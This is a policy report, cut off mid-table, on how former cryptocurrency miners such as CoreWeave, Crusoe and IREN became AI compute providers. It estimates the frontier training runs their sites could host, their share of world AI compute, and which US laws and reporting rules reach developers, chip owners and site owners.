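CoreWeave, the GPU cloud that rents Core Scientific's data halls, began by mining ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. At the end of September 2026, it had about 18 times as much power running for AI as IREN, which had 93 megawatts. Crusoe, a Denver company that began by mining bitcoin at oil wells, built the campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trains and runs models. Both companies have left mining entirely.

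### Why ether miners already owned GPUs

Bitcoin's hash function needs almost no memory, so a chip designer can fill a mining ASIC with copies of one small circuit. To prevent this, Ethereum's designers chose a hash function that depends on memory. For each guess, a machine had to read 64 random 128-byte pieces, about 8 kilobytes in total, from a table that had grown to about 5 gigabytes by 2022. Memory speed therefore limited how fast anyone could mine.

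Graphics cards have very fast memory. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a card for video games, can read 760 gigabytes a second, enough for about 93 million mining guesses. Specialised machines for mining ether existed, but they had to use similar memory, so their advantage was only modest. Most miners chose graphics cards, which they could also resell to gamers.

A card that can mine ether can also run AI software, but ether mines were poorly suited to training large models. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter (a number the model learns). A model with 20 billion parameters therefore needs about 320 gigabytes, the combined memory of 32 RTX 3080s, plus more for the data that passes through it.

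Those cards would also have to exchange results after every step. Miners usually plugged several cards into one cheap computer through cables that carried about one gigabyte a second, because mining cards have almost nothing to send. Sending one set of corrections for the 20-billion-parameter model, about 40 gigabytes, would take 40 seconds over such a cable, compared with about a tenth of a second between the chips in an H100 server.

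Nvidia's software licence for its gaming cards also bars their use in data centers, except for blockchain processing. An ether miner with a warehouse full of these cards therefore couldn't rent it out for AI without breaching the licence.

### From Atlantic Crypto to CoreWeave

CoreWeave's founders were commodities traders. According to Contrary Research, they closed their hedge fund and started Atlantic Crypto in September 2017 in a New Jersey garage owned by a founder's grandfather. Sacra's *CoreWeave's pivot to GPU cloud* reports that the company mined ether for itself and rented graphics cards to other miners. After cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2018, it began renting out cards for other work, such as rendering images. Some accounts say it became CoreWeave in 2019, while Contrary Research gives the date as October 2021.

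Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022, in a change known as the Merge. TheEnergyMag credits the Merge with much of CoreWeave's success because it freed GPUs from mining. CoreWeave's accounts only weakly support this. The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum* (2025) reports that mining brought in $9.7 million of the company's $15.8 million revenue in 2022. That summer, CoreWeave spent about $100 million on H100s, more than six times its revenue for the year.

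The new chips mattered far more than the old mining cards. Even before the Merge, the volunteer research group EleutherAI trained its 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX on 96 Nvidia A100 data-center chips at CoreWeave. Mining mainly gave CoreWeave an early start and experience in buying, powering and repairing large numbers of GPUs.

The table shows how quickly CoreWeave grew. The Block reports revenue up to 2024, and w.media's *CoreWeave's AI-focused strategy drives record US$ 5 billion revenue* (2026) reports the 2025 figures. The power figures are for the end of each period.

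| Period | Revenue | Active power | Contracted power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $15.8 million | Not published | Not published |
| 2023 | $229 million | Not published | Not published |
| 2024 | $1.9 billion | About 360 MW | About 1,300 MW |
| 2025 | $5.13 billion | Over 850 MW | 3,100 MW |
| January to September 2026 | $8.3 billion | Over 1,700 MW | Over 4,600 MW |

CoreWeave reached frontier scale within 14 months of the Merge. In November 2023, the AI lab Inflection announced a model trained on 5,000 H100s with about 10^25 operations, one of the largest training runs up to then. Inflection thanked CoreWeave for helping to build the cluster.

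### CoreWeave in the autumn of 2026

CoreWeave took in $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and raised its forecast for the year to between $13 billion and $13.3 billion, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). Its backlog of future revenue under signed contracts was $132.5 billion, about ten times the forecast.

Much of the backlog depends on data centers that are not yet running. Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) notes that CoreWeave added more than 900 megawatts of contracted power in the quarter but only about 200 megawatts of active power. About 2,900 megawatts of contracted power is not yet active, including some at sites in India and Indonesia, where CoreWeave depends on local companies for grid connections.

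CoreWeave had more than 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused cloud computing provider CoreWeave files for an estimated $3.5 billion IPO* (2025). A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 131 megawatts, while the newer chips at Denton provide nearly one H100-equivalent per kilowatt. At those rates, CoreWeave's 1,700 megawatts would today support roughly 1.3 million to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, if the company had filled all of it with chips. The chips are spread over about 50 data centers, so no single customer could use them as one cluster.

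CoreWeave, a former ether miner, rents most of its buildings. On June 30, 2026, it had $16.3 billion of operating lease liabilities, an accounting measure of the rent it still owes (CoreWeave, 2026). Core Scientific, a former Bitcoin miner, was billing CoreWeave for 485 megawatts at the end of September, so it may house more than a quarter of CoreWeave's active power.

CoreWeave's customers are mostly companies that a narrow regime would name. Microsoft supplied about 67% of its revenue in 2025. OpenAI has signed contracts worth $22.4 billion, and Meta has signed two large ones worth about $35 billion. Microsoft has a smaller share of future business because the others signed later. According to a machine-written summary, *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*, the largest customer's share of the backlog fell from about 85% to about 35% in the first nine months of 2025.

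It is less clear which leading labs have trained models there. *CEO Michael Intrator's 2025 Letter to Shareholders* states that nine of the ten leading model providers "rely on" CoreWeave, but that could include labs that use it only to answer users' requests. Anthropic's April 2026 contract, for example, is for running Claude. The evidence for training is strongest for OpenAI, since CoreWeave announced in September 2025 that an enlarged contract would support training OpenAI's next models.

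Outside the leading labs, IBM has trained its Granite models on thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at CoreWeave, according to Nvidia. Cohere, a Canadian developer of models for businesses, has also trained there. Narrow AI compute rules might not cover either company.

### Crusoe and the Abilene campus

Oil wells often also produce natural gas. Where there is no pipeline to carry the gas away, the well's owner usually burns it off in a flare. Crusoe, founded in 2018, instead burned the gas in generators beside the wells and used the electricity to mine bitcoin in shipping containers. The power was cheap because the gas had no other buyer.

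Like other Bitcoin miners, Crusoe used mining ASICs, so it had to buy GPUs for the cloud business it started alongside mining. Its oilfield sites were also unsuitable for large clusters because each was small and remote, and a well's gas output falls over time.

Crusoe therefore built its largest AI site on new land. In June 2024, it started work in Abilene on a campus owned by Lancium, an energy company that had planned the site for large electricity users. The first two of eight buildings were running by September 2025, and Crusoe planned to finish the rest by mid-2026. The full campus is designed for about 1,200 megawatts. The design includes a gas power plant of about 360 megawatts, which draws on some of Crusoe's oilfield experience.

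Oracle owns the AI chips at Abilene. The *Financial Times* reported in May 2025 that Oracle would buy about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for the campus for about $40 billion and lease the site for 15 years. At two and a half H100s per chip, that would be about a million H100-equivalents, or four times Epoch AI's estimate for Denton. Oracle rents the computing to OpenAI as part of Stargate, the joint data-center program that the two companies announced with the investment company SoftBank in January 2025.

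At Abilene, its best-known site, Crusoe is a developer and landlord. It operates clusters only in its own cloud, which is much smaller. In June 2025, Crusoe said it would buy about $400 million of AMD chips for that cloud, a hundredth of the reported cost of Oracle's chips at Abilene.

| | CoreWeave | Crusoe at Abilene | Crusoe's own cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and buildings | Mostly other companies, such as Core Scientific | Lancium owns the land; Crusoe and its investors own the buildings | Crusoe or other companies |
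| AI chips | CoreWeave, with many pledged to lenders | Oracle | Crusoe |
| Running the cluster | CoreWeave, while customers direct the work | Oracle | Crusoe, while customers direct the work |
| Models | OpenAI's, IBM's, Cohere's and many others' | OpenAI's | Customers' |

Crusoe left mining in March 2025, when it sold the business to NYDIG, a Bitcoin financial company. The sale included more than 400 of Crusoe's container data centers, and about 135 employees moved to NYDIG. Crusoe's Abilene data center was well under way by then, so the sale removed a distraction and raised some cash but didn't free any land or power for AI.

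### What they needed to grow

Nvidia chose to supply CoreWeave when almost nobody could get enough chips. It invested $100 million in the company in April 2023 and another $2 billion in January 2026, and by August 2026 it owned close to 13%, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia has also invested in Crusoe. It has good reason to support such firms, because its largest customers, including Google and Amazon, design their own AI chips, while CoreWeave buys almost everything from Nvidia.

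CoreWeave couldn't pay for the chips from its income, so it borrowed against them. In August 2023, it borrowed $2.3 billion from lenders led by the investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone, with H100s as collateral. By the end of 2024, its asset-backed borrowing had reached $12.9 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

For these loans, CoreWeave usually starts by signing a contract with a customer for several years, then puts the contract and the chips into a subsidiary. Lenders pay out the money in stages as the subsidiary buys equipment. The customer's payments cover running costs, interest and repayments before CoreWeave receives anything. If the payments stop, the lenders can take the chips.

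Lenders on loans backed by customer contracts are relying more on the customer's credit than on CoreWeave's. In November 2026, banks were marketing a $4.3 billion loan tied to CoreWeave's contract with Meta at 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate, according to Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026). Earlier that month, Dina reported that CoreWeave expected to pay 7% to 7.5% on a new loan backed by customer contracts. Some of its ordinary bonds were trading at yields above 16%, according to Wheatley's *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (2026).

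Each company could expand because it had one large customer that lenders trusted to pay. CoreWeave had Microsoft, which in 2023 needed more computing than it could build, partly to serve OpenAI. Crusoe had Oracle. After Oracle signed its lease, Crusoe and its partners raised about $15 billion for the Abilene buildings. Crusoe, valued at $2.8 billion in late 2024, could not have borrowed that much on its own credit.

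CoreWeave also needed engineers who could keep a large cluster working. Meta reported in 2024 that a training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 interruptions from unexpected faults in 54 days, or about one every three hours. CoreWeave wrote software to find and replace failing machines, hired managers from Google and Oracle, and had 2,189 employees by the end of 2025. Crusoe needed fewer cluster engineers at Abilene, where it mainly had to build quickly.

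The growth has left CoreWeave with heavy debts. It owed $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026, about $11.8 billion more than three months earlier. It paid $846 million in interest during the quarter, about four times its operating income of $207 million. Customers have begun to help cover the shortfall by paying in advance. CoreWeave received $2.1 billion this way during the quarter, according to Global Data Center Hub, and expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months.

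### Which of these IREN and others have

IREN has some version of all four: Nvidia's backing, financing for its chips, Microsoft as its main customer, and engineers who have less experience than CoreWeave's but have delivered one large cluster.

IREN is about two and a half years behind CoreWeave by revenue. It took in $200 million from AI in the September quarter, close to CoreWeave's $189 million in the first quarter of 2024. But IREN's grid connections, at more than 5,000 megawatts, exceed all the power that CoreWeave has under contract.

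IREN may still find it harder to grow as fast as CoreWeave, which borrowed its first billions when few other companies were seeking chip loans. By November 2026, investors were wary of the whole business, and CoreWeave's shares had lost more than 40% in a month, according to Wheatley. But Nvidia may make credit easier to get. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia planned to mobilise $500 billion for AI infrastructure with four large investment firms. If much of that reaches smaller GPU clouds, more former miners could afford chips.

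Bitdeer had none of the four on a comparable scale in late 2025. Hut 8, Riot and Core Scientific have large customers, but those customers or their partners supply the chips and most of the engineers. These landlords could do what Crusoe did at Abilene without ever running a cluster.

The Canadian miner HIVE shows that owning GPUs was not enough. It was one of the largest listed ether miners, with tens of thousands of graphics cards at the time of the Merge, and it also began renting some of them out. Yet in February 2026 analysts expected AI to provide only 15% of its revenue for the year. HIVE had no early customer like Microsoft and borrowed far less.

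### How far the precedent reaches

CoreWeave shows that a former miner can become a frontier-scale operator within a few years. It was mostly a mining business in 2022 and had more than 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024. Crusoe is weaker evidence that former miners can operate at that scale, but strong evidence that they can build for it quickly, because it had part of a giant campus running 15 months after breaking ground.

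Neither company trains frontier models for itself. CoreWeave probably has the equipment to do so, and it reported record results in MLPerf, an industry speed test that includes training (CoreWeave, 2026). But it faces the same obstacles as IREN, and it would also have to compete with the labs that are its customers. Its purchases of software companies also suggest that it doesn't plan to train its own models, since they give it more tools to sell to people who do.

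CoreWeave operates in public view. It listed on Nasdaq in March 2025 and joined the Nasdaq-100 index of large companies in June 2026. President Trump announced Stargate at the White House. A company that borrows billions has to tell lenders what it is buying and for whom, and a 100-megawatt site is hard to conceal.

Regulators should worry more about CoreWeave's early growth than about what it has done since becoming famous. In 2022, it was a private company with less revenue than many car dealerships, yet it bought enough H100s to begin building large clusters. A list of hyperscalers from that year would have left it out, but a year later it was helping Inflection train on one of the world's largest AI clusters. A newcomer would find it harder to do this unnoticed now, because a frontier-scale cluster needs many times Inflection's 5,000 chips and billions of dollars. A rule based on cluster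 size would also have covered CoreWeave without regulators having to predict its growth.

CoreWeave's customers are harder to identify than CoreWeave itself. Contracts on more than 130,000 of its GPUs end in 2027, and contracts on another 170,000 or so end in 2028, according to an investor's post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave's 130,000 GPUs Rolling Off Contract in 2027 Are Already Spoken For* (2026). Intrator says that customers are already competing for these GPUs. US accounting rules require a listed company to disclose when one customer supplies at least 10% of its revenue. Ten percent of CoreWeave's 2026 revenue is about $1.3 billion, enough to rent roughly 60,000 H100s for a year at $2.40 an hour, so a customer could rent slightly fewer than that without appearing in CoreWeave's accounts.

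## What a converted site could train, and how much of the world's compute former miners hold

A customer renting 60,000 H100s, about the most that could go unreported in CoreWeave's accounts, could train a model with 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. Several laws use that amount as a threshold, so it is also a useful measure for converted mines.

### How long a run would take

Training compute is the product of four numbers:

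training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of the peak achieved × time

A site with 200 megawatts of IT capacity, the size of IREN's contract with Microsoft, would hold about 183,000 H100-equivalents at OpenAI's average density. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts and about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or 917 per megawatt.

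An H100 can perform at most 9.9 × 10^14 operations (additions or multiplications) a second in the 16-bit number format that developers commonly use for training. Real runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Meta reported 38% to 43% of peak for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. The whole site would then perform:

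183,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 = 7.2 × 10^19 operations a second

At that speed, 10^26 operations take about 1.4 million seconds, or 16 days. The table repeats the calculation for other sites and for larger runs. The middle column of results is for a run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10^26 operations. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026.

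| Site | H100-equivalents | 10^26 operations | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IREN's Horizon 1, 50 MW | 47,500 | 62 days | 308 days | 615 days |
| Example site, 200 MW | 183,000 | 16 days | 80 days | 159 days |
| Core Scientific's Denton, 262 MW | 253,000 | 12 days | 58 days | 116 days |
| Riot's Corsicana, 910 MW | 835,000 | 3.5 days | 18 days | 35 days |

Horizon 1 and Denton already exist, and a training run at either could pass 10^26 operations within about two months if one customer had the whole site. Denton could match the compute used to train Grok 4 in about the same time. Corsicana will not have its full power until July 2028.

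Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models may have taken somewhat less than 10^26 operations to train. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, guesses that they use about 450 billion parameters at a time and trained on about 60 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total would be 7.3 × 10^25 operations, which Horizon 1 alone could perform in about 45 days. Anthropic hasn't published these figures, so this is only an illustration, but a single building on a former miner's campus may have enough chips to train a model of that class.

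Epoch AI estimates, however, that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In late 2025, it projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, three times what Corsicana would hold at today's density.

### Changing the assumptions

The 16-day result depends on several assumptions. The next table changes them one at a time for the 200-megawatt site.

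| Assumption | Value used above | Alternative | Days for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 917 | 658 to 1,150 | 22 to 13 |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 40% | 30% to 50% | 21 to 13 |
| Number format | 16-bit | 8-bit | 8 |
| Meaning of "200 megawatts" | IT capacity | Grid power, with Denton's losses | 24 |
| Chips in one cluster | All of them | Half of them | 32 |

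The range in the first row comes from the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, which runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. Other evidence points to a figure near the middle of the range. IREN's 76,000 chips for Microsoft work out to 950 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Epoch AI estimates 864 per megawatt for the Abilene campus in March 2026 and about 919 for CoreWeave's whole fleet at the end of 2025. A site using only actual H100s would have about 680 per megawatt, because those older chips do less computation per watt.

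The number format matters because most recent AI chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, though the 8-bit format is less precise and developers have to work around the rounding errors. The format also affects how compute is counted. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed, which works well for 16-bit training as long as every chip has the same ratio between the two speeds. Nesov puts the ratio for Nvidia's new Rubin chips at 4.4 instead of 2. If that's right, a hall full of Rubins would do less than half as much 16-bit work as the H100s it is counted as equal to.

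A site of this size could perform 10^26 operations under any plausible combination of these assumptions. The run takes 30 days with the low chip density and 30% of peak speed, or about 45 days if the 200 megawatts also turns out to be grid power. With the high density and 50% of peak speed, it takes 10 days.

Sites that install newer chips will be faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that computing performance per watt has grown by a factor of 1.34 each year. If that trend continues, chips installed at Corsicana in mid-2028 would perform about twice as many operations per second per megawatt as OpenAI's did at the end of 2025, and 10^27 operations would take 17 days instead of 35.

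### Hosting a run and carrying one out

These calculations show which sites could host a frontier training run, one about as large as those used to train the most capable models. A company needs more than power and chips to carry one out.

A training run first needs its chips to work as one cluster, because they have to combine their corrections to the model after every step. IREN originally designed its Childress network to connect 100 megawatts of chips, so a single run there may have been limited to half of the contract's chips before the upgrade that Microsoft requested.

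Developers can spread a training run over several sites, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that they may increasingly do so as single sites run short of power. This is harder than using one site because the sites have to send each other corrections to the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of corrections at two bytes each is 2 terabytes, which takes 40 seconds to send over a 400-gigabit-per-second line. Developers can lay faster lines or let each site work alone for longer between exchanges, though longer gaps can make training less effective. If developers get good at training across sites, former miners will benefit in particular, since many own several medium-sized sites rather than one giant one.

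The developer also needs the chips for weeks or months without interruption. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Few owners leave a large cluster idle, so the developer has to outbid other customers for it or sign a contract before it opens. At 40% of peak speed, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours at any site. At the market price of $2.40 an hour that Newkirk and colleagues used, that costs $168 million, and 10^27 operations cost $1.7 billion. Rental prices may now be higher. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that they had risen by about 30% that year.

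A well-funded startup could pay $168 million, but it would be taking a large risk, because a run of that size can fail to produce a good model. Developers reduce the risk by testing their methods in many smaller runs first. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who considers such experiments essential before a long run. The article uses Grok 4 to show that scale alone isn't enough. xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI's competitors had better training methods.

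Experiments can use more compute than the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, not final runs. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

A simple model gives an idea of how much this would hold back a newcomer. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

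progress in AI software ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training in 2025 and the rest to serve users, so it had roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and training at the end of the year. A newcomer with an equally good team and the whole 200-megawatt site would have 21% of that compute and, by the formula, would progress about half as fast. The exponents are rough, but the result suggests that the newcomer would find it harder to assemble the team than to get the compute. Only a few companies employ a team with recent experience of frontier training, and those companies already rent from former miners.

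Of the former miners, CoreWeave and IREN come closest to being able to carry out a frontier training run, but neither has a team that could do it. Core Scientific and Riot lack both the team and the chips, although Core Scientific's Denton site and Riot's Corsicana site are better suited to such a run than most sites in the world. At Corsicana, Riot's tenant will bring the chips and the team.

### Training takes less compute each year

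The table of run times treats 10^26 operations as a mark of a frontier model. A disclosure by Anthropic's chief science officer on December 4, 2026, made that assumption harder to defend. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations. It adds that many used considerably less and that outsiders' estimates had typically been too high.

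According to a LessWrong post about the disclosure (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), Anthropic's figure covers both the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well.

Kaplan attributes the low figures to fast progress in algorithms, meaning better ways to train a model with the same chips. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes some of the evidence. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, so most of that improvement must have come from later training.

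*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides an outside estimate that the efficiency of algorithms improves about sixfold a year. Most AI benchmarks are useful only briefly before models master them, so the researchers placed models and benchmarks on a single scale. This let them compare old and new models that had never been tested on the same benchmark, and estimate how much compute a model needed to reach a given level in different years.

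If that rate continues, a level of ability that takes 10^26 operations today will soon take much less:

| | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| IT capacity for a 90-day run | 35 MW | 6 MW | 1 MW |
| Rental cost at $2.40 per H100-hour | $168 million | $28 million | $5 million |

The last column describes a cluster about as large as Bitdeer's in October 2025. The table is not a reliable forecast, because small errors in a yearly rate compound quickly. But even at a rate of threefold a year, the 90-day run would need only 4 megawatts after two years.

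On these figures, the common argument for regulating only the largest operators, that nobody else can train a dangerous model, holds for only a limited time. A dangerous ability becomes available to medium-sized operators perhaps a year after the leaders reach it, and to small ones a year or two later. backslashN draws a similar conclusion about international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters. One proposal, Plan A, would have developers publish their algorithmic advances on the assumption that governments watch every cluster large enough to use them. If a few thousand chips are enough, governments would have to watch far more sites.

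There are several reasons to think that large operators will keep an advantage. Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Kaplan wrote of "most" Claude models. The strongest ones, such as Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may well have used more, and Nesov guesses about 3 × 10^26 operations for Fable 5.0. Nesov estimates that a developer using newer methods could now match it with about 10^26, a threefold reduction in less than a year. That run would still occupy the 200-megawatt site for 16 days.

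Some algorithmic advances also help mainly at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A method called mixture of experts, which uses only part of a model for each token, might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A small operator would gain little from such a method and might not discover it, because it would hardly seem worthwhile in small experiments. So the sixfold rate, which reflects what large developers achieved, probably overstates how fast compute requirements fall for small ones.

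A newcomer also has to learn the methods. Leading labs no longer publish most of them, although staff change jobs and developers of open models describe some of their own. The labs also apply the same advances to their larger clusters, so they stay ahead even as others reach the level the labs were at last year. Kaplan nonetheless describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli's analysis supports this view. Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the growth of its research compute, and takes this as a reason to regulate research compute.

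The largest operators therefore matter most for new AI capabilities. A former miner with 50 megawatts of its own chips is already large enough to matter for existing ones, and IREN passed that size in the third quarter of 2026.

### Who owns the world's AI chips

Even if a medium-sized site is enough for a dangerous training run, former miners matter less if they hold only a tiny share of the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI, which has the best public data on this, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

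No company publishes a full list of its chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei have delivered, mostly from reported revenue and average prices, and then divides them among buyers. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI splits that half among them using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's capital spending. It assigns the chips that Google and Amazon design to those two companies, which is partly why the hyperscalers' share of all compute (71%) is higher than their share of Nvidia compute (about 60%).

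Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had about 781,000 H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. It based this on the power capacity CoreWeave published each quarter that year and its own estimates of which chips the company added and how much power each one uses. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that such a fleet should have earned $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

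Epoch AI puts compute that it can't assign to a known buyer in a category called "Other", which holds roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute. This category includes dozens of smaller GPU clouds, many projects supported by foreign governments, and companies such as Tesla, IREN and Bitdeer. For a regulator, this is the least satisfactory part of the data, because Epoch AI can't list the owners that a narrow regime would be most likely to miss.

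Former miners hold only a small part of the compute outside the five hyperscalers, xAI and CoreWeave. At the end of 2025, about 22% of the compute ever sold belonged to this remaining group. That is about 4.4 million of Epoch AI's world total of around 20 million H100-equivalents, including Chinese companies' chips. IREN had 41 megawatts running for AI at the end of June 2026, or about 38,000 H100-equivalents, and presumably less six months earlier, so it held less than 1% of the group's compute. Smuggling involves more compute than IREN has. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls.

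### What former miners own and what they house

Epoch AI's data on owners doesn't cover landlords, so their share of compute needs a separate estimate. The table converts capacity in operation at the end of September 2026 at 917 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The Abilene figures come from Epoch AI and are for March.

| Company | IT capacity running | H100-equivalents it owns | H100-equivalents in its buildings |
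|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 1,700 MW | 1,560,000 | Not counted, because it rents most of its buildings |
| IREN | 93 MW | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| Core Scientific | 485 MW | None | 445,000 |
| Crusoe at Abilene | 590 MW | None | 510,000 |
| Riot | 25 MW | None | 23,000 |
| Total | | About 1.64 million | About 1.06 million |

Calculating shares from these figures requires a world total for the same date. Epoch AI estimates that 12 million to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. The range is wide because nobody knows how long buyers take to install their chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, 25 million to 33 million were running by the end of September 2026.

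Former miners then owned about 5% to 7% of the world's running AI compute, nearly all of it CoreWeave's. IREN, the largest owner among the former Bitcoin miners covered here, had about 0.3%.

Buildings that belong to former miners held about 3% to 4% of the world's compute. Nearly half of that was at Abilene, which Crusoe built on land that never had a mine. Without Abilene, the share was about 2%, and part of that was also at sites that never had a mine.

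The estimate for buildings is probably too low, because Crusoe has kept building at Abilene since March and the table leaves out Cipher and TeraWulf. If Abilene had reached its planned million H100-equivalents and Cipher and TeraWulf had 400 megawatts running between them, the share would be 6% to 8%. Core Scientific's figure may be too high, though, because it bills for 485 megawatts but CoreWeave may not have filled all of that space with chips. Both columns also leave out Crusoe's own cloud, which is small compared with CoreWeave.

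Former miners own or house about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, or 7% to 9% of the world total. The two columns add up to 2.7 million because they count 530,000 H100-equivalents twice. CoreWeave owns the chips at Core Scientific's sites, so they appear once as chips CoreWeave owns and once as chips Core Scientific houses. IREN's chips also appear twice, because it owns both the chips and the buildings.

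A total could even count Abilene's chips three times. Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so its data on owners lists Abilene's chips under Oracle. Its data on users lists the same chips under OpenAI, and a list of former miners' sites would include them under Crusoe. Each entry is correct for its own list, but a news report that added all three would make the campus look three times its actual size.

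Counting signed contracts would make the former miners look much larger. Riot's leases alone cover enough capacity for about a million H100-equivalents, nearly all of it at sites that have not opened yet. But compute elsewhere is growing too. CoreWeave doubled its active power between December 2025 and September 2026, yet its share of the world's compute barely changed because the total also roughly doubled.

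### Who uses the chips

Data on owners can mislead in another way, because OpenAI and Anthropic own few of the chips they use. Epoch AI therefore made separate estimates of how much compute the five largest frontier developers had at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, best estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
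| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% to 51% of what was running. Epoch AI thinks the share is most likely under half. The estimates for Google and Meta are the least certain, because both companies also use their chips for other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

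So a rule that bound only these five developers would leave around half of the world's AI compute uncovered. Hyperscalers own much of that half, which they use for their own products or rent to others. Extending the rule to hyperscalers' chips would cover much more, but it would still miss some compute held by smaller GPU clouds, including IREN's, and their customers.

This remainder may shrink. In an Epoch AI example, OpenAI and Anthropic together have a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples, so their share would double in two and a half years. Anthropic's leases at Corsicana, Rockdale and River Bend would contribute to that growth. The leased space could hold about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, as many as Anthropic had in total at the end of 2025.

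## Which laws reach a converted site, and through whom

A government that wants to oversee AI training at a former mine can put duties on the developer, the chip owner or the site owner. The developer knows what it is training and can test the result. The chip owner usually knows how large the cluster is and who pays for it. The site owner may know little more than how much power the tenant uses. At Corsicana, Anthropic will be both developer and chip owner. At Denton, OpenAI is apparently the developer, CoreWeave the chip owner and Core Scientific the site owner, so a law that binds one of them may not bind the other two.

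As of early December 2026, the main laws in force bind AI developers and companies that export chips. In 2024 the US government had planned to require owners of large computing clusters to report them, and a company the size of IREN would have been close to the reporting threshold.

### The plan to count large clusters

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It required companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about the training, their security and their safety tests. It also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry.

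The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, proposed a permanent version in September 2024. Companies would have reported every quarter, including on anything they planned to do in the next six months. A cluster would have counted if it linked its machines at more than 300 gigabits per second and had a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

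The threshold equals about 101,000 H100s running 16-bit calculations, or 110 megawatts of IT capacity at OpenAI's average density. But the proposal didn't specify a number format, and half as many chips would reach the threshold at the faster 8-bit speed. The table applies both readings to sites from earlier sections.

| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Share of threshold, 16-bit | Share of threshold, 8-bit |
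|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdeer's whole AI cloud, October 2025 | Under 1,000 | Under 1% | Under 2% |
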